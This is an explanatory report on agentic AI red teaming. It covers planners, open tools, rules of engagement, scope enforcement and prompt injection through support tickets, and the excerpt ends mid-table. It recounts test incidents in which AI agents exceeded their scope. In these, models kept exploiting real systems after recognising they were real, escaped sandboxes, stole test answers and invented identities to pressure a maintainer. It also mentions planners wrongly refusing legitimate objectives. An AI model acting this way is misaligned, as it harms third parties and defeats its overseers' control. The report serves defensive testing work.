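# Agentic AI red teaming: automated planners that test models, endpoints and retrieval pipelines within an authorised scope

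## What agentic red teaming is and what it tests

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, with its owner's permission, to find and report failures. In agentic red teaming, an AI agent does much of the testing. A person gives the agent a goal, a set of testing tools and a permitted target, and the agent decides which inputs to send, reads the replies and plans the next step. The targets are also AI systems, mostly products that contain a large language model, the kind of program that answers typed questions in text.

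For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that customers ask about their parcels. The assistant must never reveal one customer's order to another, and the shop wants to find out before a stranger does whether anyone can talk it into doing so.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers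 against classified systems.

Computer security practitioners then developed conventions for red teaming, such as rules of engagement, the written permissions and limits that testers and the system's owner agree on before a test begins. AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" faster than they adopted these conventions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional ones. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, and none of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component.

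People also use the term in different ways. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the meaning as still "fuzzy" because the organisations that do the work are still forming their practices.

Majumdar and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that red teaming began as a way of questioning plans, while most AI red teaming only attacks existing models. A red team in the older sense would ask whether the shop's assistant needs access to order records at all, which probing the assistant can't answer. The objection is fair, and it limits what automation can replace. But they accept that testers could structure and automate a large proportion of what is now called red teaming, and planners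 can take on that work.

### What a tester can aim at

The target is the exact system being tested, including its version, settings, filters, tools and data. If the shop swaps the model or loosens a filter, last month's results are for a different target.

The simplest case is a bare model, where the tester sends text straight to the model with none of the shop's software in between. To try the order example, the tester might put invented records for two customers into the model's instructions, forbid it to share them, and see whether it shares them anyway. A leak would show that the model can reveal records it was told to protect, but not whether the shop's full system would do the same.

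An application is the model plus everything the shop has built around it, which may include a login, a filter on replies and a tool that looks up orders by number. The tester reaches the application through an endpoint, the address or interface through which a model or application receives requests. The application can leak order details simply because the lookup tool doesn't check who made the request and the model passes on whatever the tool returns. Sinha and colleagues argue that a vulnerability in a complex AI system is more likely to come from the way the model and software depend on each other than from the model alone.

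A retrieval pipeline is the part of an application that stores documents, finds relevant ones and passes them to a model, a technique usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If an assistant answers from old support tickets, the search step may fetch another customer's ticket because it resembles the question. Documents can also contain prompt injections, which are text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page or tool result. For example, a ticket that one customer files could influence another customer's answer.

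A tester who works only through an endpoint has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal state. An outside attacker normally has the same access.

### Four degrees of automation

A probe is one test input, or one short sequence of inputs, sent to the target. The attack goal is the unwanted behaviour that a series of probes is meant to cause, here a reply containing somebody else's order. Every test also needs a judge, which is the person, rule, classifier or model that decides whether a probe succeeded. The degrees of automation differ mainly in who or what chooses the next probe.

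In fully manual red teaming, a person thinks of the prompts, types them, judges the responses and takes notes. For example, someone at the shop opens two test accounts, logs in as one customer, asks about the other's parcel, and tries another angle when the model refuses. A study of people who do this to language models, summarised by NVIDIA, counted 35 techniques across twelve strategies and found the work to be manual, a team effort and never malicious. The strength of manual testing is exploration and novelty, but nobody can repeat it exactly after a software update.

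A scanner with a fixed prompt set sends every prompt in a list written in advance, regardless of the replies, and can be rerun at any time. The shop's set might hold two hundred ways of asking for the other account's order, with a simple rule that counts a reply as a hit if it contains the order number. A person still has to choose the prompts, connect the target, pick or write the rule and review the hits. Sending each prompt several times is useful because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, lists estimating how likely a failure is among the benefits of testing at scale.

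The usual summary of such a run is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals or attempts that the judge counts as successful. Interpreting an ASR requires knowing which of the two was counted. If the shop sends its 200 prompts five times each and six of the 1,000 replies leak the order, the ASR is 0.6% by attempts but 100% by goals, because the scanner reached its only goal.

In a scripted loop, the script sends a probe to the target, passes the refusal to a second model to write a better version, and tries again. It stops when the judge reports success or the query budget runs out. The query budget is the number of calls to the target that the tester may make for a goal or an engagement. At the shop, the loop might start with a plain question about the other customer's parcel and be using quite different words twenty rounds later. But a person chose the method beforehand, which was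 to rewrite a chat message, and the loop cannot switch to trying the ticket store. The person also supplies the attacking model, the goal, the judge's criteria and the limit on rounds.

Much of the early research led up to this design. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe two later methods in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) fed the target's replies back to the attacking model so that it could refine its prompts. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) replaced the single line of rewrites with a branching search that drops weak branches.

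A planner is an AI agent that chooses each probe, along with the method and tools, based on the goal and the results so far. At the shop, it might begin with direct questions and find that the assistant quotes old tickets. It might then switch, without being scripted to, to filing a harmless marked ticket from one test account and checking whether the marker appears in the other. The planner runs in a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, limits and a loop to run in. The harness keeps a trace, the full record of prompts, replies, tool calls and scores. A person still has to set the goal, scope and budget beforehand, and afterwards read the trace and turn a raw success into a finding, which is a reviewed record of one failure with its evidence, severity and conditions.

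*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the field as converging on agents of this kind, which plan and have memory, as tests grow longer and involve more tools. Dheekonda and colleagues, who work for the security company Dreadnode, describe the company's version. An operator states an objective in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the test from more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms (ways of altering a prompt's form) and 130 scorers. They argue that as a library of techniques grows, people find it harder to choose and combine them, until operators spend more time building workflows than probing. They report that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. This is a vendor's account of time saved, and it doesn't show whether planners find more flaws than people or fixed prompts do.

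### Where a script ends and a planner begins

Dheekonda and colleagues distinguish agentic tools from older ones by the interface, where operators now describe what they want instead of writing code. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, distinguish them by "where control lives". Software that turned one English sentence into a fixed workflow, and then ran it to the end regardless of the replies, would be agentic by the interface test but a script by the control test. The control test is more useful because it depends on what the software can do when a probe fails.

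Noumi and colleagues also propose a number for it:

α = I(P; O) / H(P)

P is the sequence of tool calls the system made in a run, and O is the sequence of observations it received. The entropy of the plan, H(P), measures how unpredictable the plan is. The mutual information, I(P; O), measures how much of that unpredictability disappears once the observations are known. A scanner that always runs the same steps has zero plan entropy, and in that case α is defined as 0, regardless of how capable its model is. If the observations fully determine the plan, α is 1.

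One suggested way to estimate α from logs is to compare how much the plan varies over repeated runs on one target with how much it varies across different targets. In a hypothetical example, a system follows any of four plans with equal probability across many targets (2 bits of entropy), but only one of two equally likely plans on any given target (1 bit). What the system learned about the target explains one of the two bits, so α is 0.5.

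The formula can give a high score to a planner that ignores its observations. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is just as high when the plan shapes the observations as when the observations shape the plan. For example, a program that picks its tools at random would score a perfect 1 if each tool returned recognisably different output, because the observations would reveal the whole plan. The suggested estimate, which compares logs, happens to avoid this problem. It would give the program 0, because the program's plans vary as much on one target as on many.

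Even a sound estimate would not cleanly separate a scripted loop from a planner. Noumi and colleagues count a tool's arguments as part of each call, and a loop that rewords its message after every refusal changes those arguments constantly. It helps to ask separately whether the software can choose only the wording or also the method. Noumi and colleagues add that greater autonomy makes a run harder to reproduce, with every increase in α.

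### The main open tools

Dheekonda and colleagues count garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, all open source, among the most widely adopted tools. None of the three fits clearly into a single degree any more.

garak is the closest to a plain scanner. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, although in garak's vocabulary a probe is a plugin that sends a batch of prompts, not a single input. Detectors check the replies, five per prompt by default. NVIDIA hosts the project, which carries an Apache licence, and the current release on 5 December 2026 was 0.18.0. It accepts anything from a bare model to a full application with tools and guardrails. It has also outgrown fixed lists: some of its probes now adapt to the replies, including one that implements TAP.

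PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page listed 1.2.1 as the current release on 4 December 2026. The toolkit has a graphical interface for manual testing, and a command-line scanner and Python framework for scanning and scripted loops. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, PyRIT moved Microsoft's team from fully manual probing to probing with automated support.

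Microsoft has also built PyRIT into a product, which it presented in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) and extended that November from models to agentic pipelines. Microsoft (2025) describes PyRIT's reusable attack strategies and orchestration, which sound more like a set of scripted loops than the planner a reader might expect from the product's name.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested PyRIT and found in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) that it examines how a model responds but does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or tool calls. For the shop, this means PyRIT could catch a reply that contains a stranger's order, but some other check would be needed to catch an assistant that fetched the order and left it out of the reply. The Alliance's title uses "agentic AI red teaming" to mean any testing of AI agents, including by a person,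 whereas in this report it means testing by an automated planner, even if the target is a simple chatbot.

Promptfoo started from ordinary software testing. Developers list the prompts, targets and checks in a configuration file and run it alongside their code. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) show the project moving steadily up the scale. In July 2025 it added a strategy in which an AI agent interprets a tester's plain-language instructions over many turns. In November it added another that adapts to the target's replies, and in January 2026 it added a retrieval test that checks whether a RAG system attributes its sources properly. Promptfoo now runs scripted loops and in places comes close to planning, although the tester still selects the strategies.

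OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which teams use to test OpenAI's models and those of its rivals. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March, subject to closing conditions, and said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI coworkers. Promptfoo's project page now describes it as "part of OpenAI" and still open source under the MIT licence. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo in its place. Cankurt's *Promptfoo*, a third-party review updated in November 2026, lists 0.121.11 as the newest release and calls the open-source project's future unclear. However, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to maintain the project and keep supporting many providers.

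### AI agents that attack ordinary networks

Researchers also use AI agents to break into conventional computer systems, and this separate literature shares much of the same vocabulary. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys this work, including AutoPentester, a system that takes only a network address and runs standard security tools against it step by step. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out lateral movement, the spread of an intruder from one machine to the next. In its preliminary results, the agents completed more tasks with an expert's plan than when they worked autonomously. In this work a language model attacks a network, whereas in agentic red teaming as defined here the target also contains a model.

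Researchers disagree about how separate AI red teaming should be from conventional security testing. Noumi and colleagues treat it as one of four concerns that a single security agent should cover, along with reading source code, testing the running application and chaining small flaws into a full exploit. Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge because attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

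The example of the shop's assistant partly supports the merger. A lookup tool that never checks who is asking has an ordinary software bug, which a conventional tester could have found without a language model. But permission to question the assistant doesn't extend to attacking the server it runs on, and a planner free to choose its own methods may come across the server while testing the assistant.

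## Setting the authorised scope before testing

Before the first probe, the organisation and its testers have to settle in the rules of engagement whether a planner may interact with a server it comes across. According to the glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), these rules give the team authority to carry out defined activities "without the need for additional permissions". Their wording therefore matters, because a planner may act on a gap in the rules within seconds, whereas a human tester can phone someone and ask.

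### The 2008 template

NIST published a template for these rules in 2008, in SP 800-115, its guide to security testing. The guide is still in use, and GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government contract template, includes it among its reference documents.

The template starts with the purpose of the test, its boundaries, assumptions and risks. It then covers the names of everyone on the test team and of their contacts at the organisation, the testing hours, the places the team will work from and the tools it will use. Under targets, the two sides list the systems the team may test and, in an "exclude list", those it may not. They also agree which activities they allow, whether the team may install or change files, and how it will store, send and destroy the data it collects.

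The part on incidents covers the criteria for halting the test, what the team does if it damages something or a real attacker appears during the test, and how testing resumes. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign the document. NIST also advises testers to log every step, partly so that the organisation can tell their activity apart from that of real adversaries. The trace of a planner's run already provides such a log.

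### What an AI target adds

NIST's template identifies a target by its network address or something similar. That isn't enough for the shop's assistant, because the model and its instructions can change behind the same address. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center (TAIRC), proposes recording the model version, the date of access, the filters and the user's role, along with several things that a conventional system doesn't have:

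- The system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the shop gives the model. One added sentence can close a leak or open one.
- The retrieval sources and their date.
- The state of its memory. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, Monday's probes can change Tuesday's replies, so the testers need to agree whether to clear it between attempts.
- The tools it can call. It also matters whose permissions it uses when it calls them.
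- The sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A probe that fails at one setting may succeed at another.

If a provider won't disclose one of these, the essay recommends recording the gap as a limitation rather than filling it with an assumption.

The essay puts identifying the decision the test will inform, and who owns that decision, before all this. A shop deciding whether to launch needs a different test from one checking a vendor's claim about a filter. If the shop wants to know how often ordinary customers will accidentally see a stranger's order, it shouldn't commission a red team, because an adversary's success shows only that someone can trigger the failure.

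Recent guides for AI testing all begin with planning. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which the software security foundation OWASP published on 20 October, makes it the first of eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a company that contributed to the manual, says this phase of the manual's July draft covers defining objectives, assembling the right skills and setting rules of engagement. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* summarises the Cloud Security Alliance's August 2025 guide, which has a preparation phase in which testers define scenarios, set up isolated environments and prepare their tools and scripts.

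The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides preparation into five steps: deciding to launch the test, finding the budget and any outside contractor, planning, preparing the environment, and confirming whom to call when something goes wrong. The people who plan and run the attacks should be independent of the manager responsible for the target. The two sides agree in advance on stop/go criteria and on how to share an urgent vulnerability before the report is ready.

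The hardest choice in that guide is whether to test the live system or a staging copy. Probing the live system can slow it down for customers and set off its defences. If the system learns from its users' messages, the probes can also degrade it, and the owner may struggle to restore it. A staging copy avoids these problems but may give different results. Either way, the testers may ask the owner to suppress some alerts, which is risky if a real attack arrives during the test. The plan should also cover rate limits. Where a commercial service caps the number of queries, the guide tells testers not to flood it or send single queries that need a lot of computation.

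### Testing agents that left their scope

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests. The agents were attacking ordinary computer systems rather than questioning a chatbot, mostly in tests of hacking ability. In the two best-documented cases, the testers had switched off filters that normally block misuse. But testers could just as easily make the same mistakes in scope when testing the shop's assistant.

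Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. In six runs, a model gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all. The model's task in these exercises was to find a secret planted on another machine. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had made it available. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

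In four of the runs, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real website, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. In a different exercise, another model that couldn't reach its target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

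UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Staff ended every run within about an hour of the first alert, on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

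The rates in the two reports, about one run in 23,500 and one in 12, aren't comparable. Anthropic counted every run where internet access might have been possible, while UK AISI counted runs of a hard exercise with open internet access.

Two other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI reported that models in an internal test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to IBM, the models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. IBM also describes a Meta model that got unintended internet access through a misconfiguration and exploited a flaw in an outside service.

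The case closest to a commercial engagement involves AWS Security Agent, an automated testing product from Amazon. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that a researcher got the agent to test websites outside its scope by manipulating the step that verifies who owns a site. The agent also tested more aggressively than intended.

Difficulty seems to make this behaviour more likely. UK AISI found that some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope, although in other runs agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. Anthropic now tells its outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable. A red team can't do that, because it is testing whether anyone can make the assistant leak an order. It can instead give the planner a budget and let it finish with a result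 of "no failure found".

### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules that the company wrote after the incidents for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Every prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Testers should phrase a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the model may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

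Anthropic thinks that clearly stating the scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. That is plausible but unproven, and at the end of August the company was still rerunning models in altered environments to understand what had happened. Practitioners who build testing agents told Axios that they also had to add rules of engagement, and one called the agent "relentless" (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026).

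Even a clear instruction leaves room for interpretation. A planner told to test only the shop's assistant might still follow a tracking link from the assistant to a courier's website. The assistant's replies can also contain text that other people wrote, so a prompt injection in an old ticket could redirect the planner as well as the assistant.

IANS advises organisations to enforce scope outside the model, so that it holds however the planner interprets its prompt. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* notes that there was no such control between the model and the open internet in the tests that went wrong at Irregular, the security company that ran the exercises for Anthropic. Engineers found the failure only when they looked for it afterwards.

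The simplest enforced limit is an allowlist, a list of addresses that the harness may contact, with a gateway that drops every other request. The list should hold exact addresses, since a company name can match the wrong company. It also has to separate reading from writing. An allowlist that included the code-sharing site GitHub for downloads would not by itself have stopped UK AISI's agent from posting there, and the institute is now building finer network controls. An allowlist on the planner does not restrict the target. If the shop's assistant can send emails, a probe can make it email a stranger while the planner contacts only the permitted address.

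Test credentials deal with some of that. An account that can see only invented orders can't expose a real one through its own permissions, but a faulty lookup tool might. That is a reason to keep real orders out of the test system. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is meant to contain whatever the planner runs on its own machine. But OpenAI's models escaped one, so Anthropic wants the model under test to probe the sandbox for weaknesses first, under close human supervision.

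With a spending cap, the gateway or provider refuses calls after a set number or cost. This limits how much a planner can do, but not which kinds of action it can take. To control those, the harness can pause before certain actions and wait for a person to approve them. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, one security company's published terms, requires approval for steps such as creating accounts or changing passwords, with the client expected to respond within two business days. A planner would have to stop or work on something else while it waited, so approval suits rare and risky steps better than routine ones.

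Some limits, such as "don't deceive the shop's staff", are hard to express as a network rule. For these, a monitor given the scope can review the planner's reasoning and actions as it works. Anthropic's monitor checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape the test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor is itself a model that can make mistakes, so it should supplement the allowlist and the test accounts.

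### Checking an agent's conduct against the rules

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model can tell if an agent kept to its rules during penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with permission. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company behind the red-teaming agent described earlier.

The evaluation starts with a broad requirement, such as respecting the scope document, and splits it repeatedly until each piece is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent avoided interacting with a particular machine. A separate instance of the judge, a language model with tools for searching the trace, answers each question. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, and a weighted average of the answers gives the score for the level above.

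The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and attacked a practice network of five machines, making an average of 138 tool calls per test. The researchers had 13 models grade three of its traces, five times each, and compared the grades with those of human experts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

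| Judge | Overall F1 | F1 on operational security | Cost per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.50 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.88 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.07 | $0.82 |
| Random answers | 0.49 | not given | not given |

Operational security covers how carefully the agent worked, for example whether it checked for defensive software before acting. The best judge overall was mediocre at assessing this, and Haiku was nearly useless. Haiku's overall score still looks respectable because most of the rubric's questions were about whether the agent had reached its objectives. For a judge meant to monitor conduct, the scores for conduct are more informative than the overall score.

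In some runs, the agent attacked an account named "vagrant" that the rubric had put off limits. Many of the open-weight judges looked at a handful of tool calls, didn't see the name, and passed the agent with more than a hundred calls unread. Stronger judges searched for the name. A plain text search would find it without a model, and testers should use one wherever a rule names a specific account or address.

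Other errors came from the rubric's wording. It forbade brute-forcing credentials (guessing them by mass trial), and some judges counted offline cracking of stolen password hashes as a violation, though the experts did not. More specific wording fixed such errors. A planner could misread its own limits in the same way, so it makes sense to word the scope just as specifically.

The study covers only three traces from one agent on one network, and its judges are 2025 models that newer ones have surpassed. Caldwell and colleagues also graded the runs after they had finished, which was too late to prevent any damage.

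### Who has to give permission

The shop can authorise tests only of what it controls. Its assistant probably runs on a cloud company's machines, uses another company's model and links to a courier, and the shop's signature doesn't bind any of them. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells testers to comply with third-party providers' terms and to notify organisations whose systems the test may affect. It also suggests that contracts with outside testers cover confidentiality, subcontracting and liability. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the contract and the insurance to state that they cover the AI's autonomous actions.

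Testers can easily overlook the provider of the attacking model. A planner's traffic can look like an attack to that provider, whose terms may forbid the work or whose filters may block it. Access with fewer safeguards can come with conditions, as it does under Anthropic's rules for outside testers.

American law gives another reason to ask everyone for permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords with it, according to Mondaq. The same court is considering how such laws apply to AI agents that act for a user. Kerr (2026) reports in *AI Agents and the CFAA* that the court heard argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity*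 in June 2026, at the preliminary injunction stage.

The law is less clear when an agent enters a system that nobody told it to enter. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems through an unknown flaw would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex with an autonomous agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also treats a company's liability under the Act as an open question. The Act requires intent, and legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil suits to be based instead on negligence, meaning a failure to take precautions against foreseeable harm. As more such incidents become public, testers who leave out an allowlist will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

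The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which predates autonomous agents, and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be an offence. Contracts can apply even where criminal law is uncertain. For example, UK AISI reports that GitHub confirmed breaches of its terms of service.

Safe harbours are promises not to pursue people who test in good faith. They matter most to outsiders who test a product uninvited. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* examines seven leading AI developers and finds that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. It proposes that companies voluntarily commit to protecting such research, and that researchers in return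 protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, announced a framework along these lines for AI testing. According to CyberScoop, it builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy under which the department no longer seeks criminal charges for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a company that adopts the framework can waive only its own claims. Neither would protect the shop's testers if their planner entered the courier's systems.

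### A one-page scope for the shop's assistant

The table applies all this to the order example. The details are invented, and a real scope would attach the full configuration.

| Item | What the parties agree | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open the assistant to all customers on 1 February; the head of customer service decides | Signature before testing |
| Attack goal | Make the assistant reveal test customer B's order to test customer A | Goal fixed in the harness |
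| Target | Staging copy, build 4.2, with its model version, system prompt, filters, memory, order lookup tool, sampling settings and a test copy of the ticket store | Run ends if the configuration changes |
| Off limits | Live shop, payment system, courier's site, the server underneath, all other addresses | Allowlist with two addresses: the staging endpoint and the attacking model |
| Permitted methods | Any chat message; support tickets from accounts A and B | Credentials that work only in staging |
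| Methods needing approval | File uploads, new accounts | Harness pauses for the test lead |
| Forbidden methods | Password guessing, flooding, contacting staff or customers | No tools for these in the harness; assistant's email tool disconnected; monitor |
| Data | Invented records only; testers encrypt the traces and delete them after 90 days | No real records in staging; restricted storage |
| Rate and cost | 20 calls a minute, 3,000 calls in total, $400 | Counter at the gateway; provider's spending cap |
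| Stop conditions | Any real personal data, any blocked request to another address, or errors on 5% of calls | Monitor ends the run and alerts the test lead |
| Authority to halt | The test lead or the shop's duty engineer, without consulting anyone | Either can revoke the credentials |
| Permissions | Shop, hosting company, providers of both models | Credentials issued only once all four have agreed in writing |

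At 20 calls a minute, the planner can use up its whole budget in two and a half hours. The test lead and the duty engineer need to be at their desks throughout, because a review the next morning would be too late to stop anything.

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends fixing the target, the authority and the safety boundary, and leaving testers free within them. A common objection is that such rules make a test predictable and stifle discovery, and the paper accepts that this can happen when the rules dictate every prompt. The rules in the table leave the planner free to send any message, in any order, and to combine chat with tickets.

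Limiting the scope does make the test somewhat less realistic. A real attacker would not respect the exclusions, and the staging copy may lack the one badly worded ticket that causes a leak in the live shop. UK AISI gave its agents internet access for a similar reason, to measure what a capable attacker could do. The shop accepts some loss of realism to avoid harming its customers or the courier, and it should list whatever it excluded as untested.

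The shop can also widen the scope later. Suppose the planner finds that the lookup tool accepts any order number from anyone. The planner could go on to test how much of the database it can read, but it has already reached its goal, so the harness stops and keeps the evidence. If the shop then wants to know more, the parties sign a new page.

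## How a planner chooses the next probe

Once all the parties have signed the scope for the shop's assistant, the planner has one goal, two test accounts and a limit of 3,000 calls. Most of the messages it could send would not bring it closer to that goal, so the value of the test depends largely on how it chooses among them.

Published planners mostly work in a loop. The planner reads the goal and scope, makes a plan, picks a type of probe from a library, sends one, receives a score for the reply and updates its memory. It then continues with the same approach, switches to another or stops.

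### The loop, step by step

The planner first has to turn the goal into something a judge can check. For example, "Reveal test customer B's order to test customer A" doesn't specify whether a delivery date without a name counts. The planner may record a general remark about delivery times as a leak if it interprets the goal too loosely, or miss a real leak if it interprets the goal too strictly. Dheekonda and colleagues list misread objectives among the weaknesses of Dreadnode's agent.

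A planner may also refuse the goal. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda describes cases where the model behind the agent misclassified a legitimate objective as harmful and refused to build the test. A refusal is easy to spot in the trace, but a planner that accepted the goal and then sent only mild probes would be harder to notice.

A planner needs some picture of the target before it can choose a probe. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that reads the target's specification before sending anything. The system lists the places where untrusted text can get in, the tools that fetch that text and the tools that could do harm with it. At the shop, one route for an attack would run from a customer's ticket through the search step to another customer's chat. A planner with only black-box access has to infer these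 routes from the target's replies. If it misses one at this stage, it may never notice, because its memory records only what it tried.

The planner then chooses a type of probe, such as rewording a request, spreading it over several messages or placing text in a document. It can base this choice on how often each type has worked before, how well each suits the goal and what the target has done so far.

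In ASPIRE, one part of the system first decides which consequence, method and entry point to test, and a separate part then writes the message. He et al. split the work this way so that the search doesn't narrow to rewording one prompt.

Rewording also causes drift, where the probe gradually moves away from what the test is about. After ten rewrites, the shop's planner might ask the assistant what a typical order looks like. The assistant invents one, and a judge that doesn't check it carefully counts it as customer B's.

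A pass or fail result gives the planner little help in choosing the next probe. ASPIRE breaks a failed attempt into stages: whether the target retrieved the planted text, changed its plan because of it, called the tool and caused the harmful effect. If the search step never fetched the shop's test ticket, the planner needs a ticket that the search will find. If the assistant read the ticket and ignored it, the planner needs a different approach. A wrong score is worse than an uninformative one, since a false success can end the run and a false failure can make the planner abandon a good approach.

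The planner's last decision is whether to continue. Planners can repeat earlier attempts, especially when their record of them is too long to fit into the model's input or too vague to use. They can also waste most of a budget on an approach that almost worked. The table shows an invented example of a successful run at the shop.

| Calls used | What the planner has learned | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
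| 0 | The assistant can search tickets and look up orders | Asks directly in chat |
| 40 | The assistant refuses every time, but once quotes an old ticket | Switches to tickets |
| 55 | A harmless marker in B's ticket turns up in A's chat | Looks for order details in tickets |
| 90 | A reply contains B's invented order number | Stops and keeps the trace |

A run without memory could have spent all 3,000 calls on the first row.

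### AutoRedTeamer and its three memories

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a planner with a separate module for most of these steps. A risk analyser takes a broad category, such as hate speech, or a specific behaviour and breaks it into components. It pairs each component with realistic scenarios and the harmful outcome to look for. A test-case generator then writes the cases, each with a description, an input and a statement of what failure would look like.

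The strategy designer, a language model, reads a case and chooses a method from the library. It records why the method should suit that case, so a person reading the trace can check the reasoning. After each attempt, an evaluator scores the reply against the original risk, and a relevance check measures whether the case has drifted from the scope. The generator replaces cases that have drifted too far and varies those that remain relevant but keep failing.

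The strategy designer draws on three kinds of memory:

- Long-term memory holds past test cases and the methods used on them. The system looks up the cases most similar to the current one.
- A table of running figures holds each method's success rate, its cost in queries and the number of times the planner has used it.
- Short-term memory holds the sequence of methods already applied to the current case.

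For the shop, the long-term memory might hold a record of an earlier test on a bank's assistant that also searched old messages. The running figures might show that one method usually works but takes forty calls. The short-term memory would stop the planner from repeating an attempt it made five minutes earlier. A second agent reads research papers and adds new methods from them to the library.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They left out the test-case generator because HarmBench supplied the requests. The success rate is the share of requests that the target complied with, as judged by GPT-4o.

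| Method | Llama-3.1-70B: success | Llama-3.1-70B: queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: success | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
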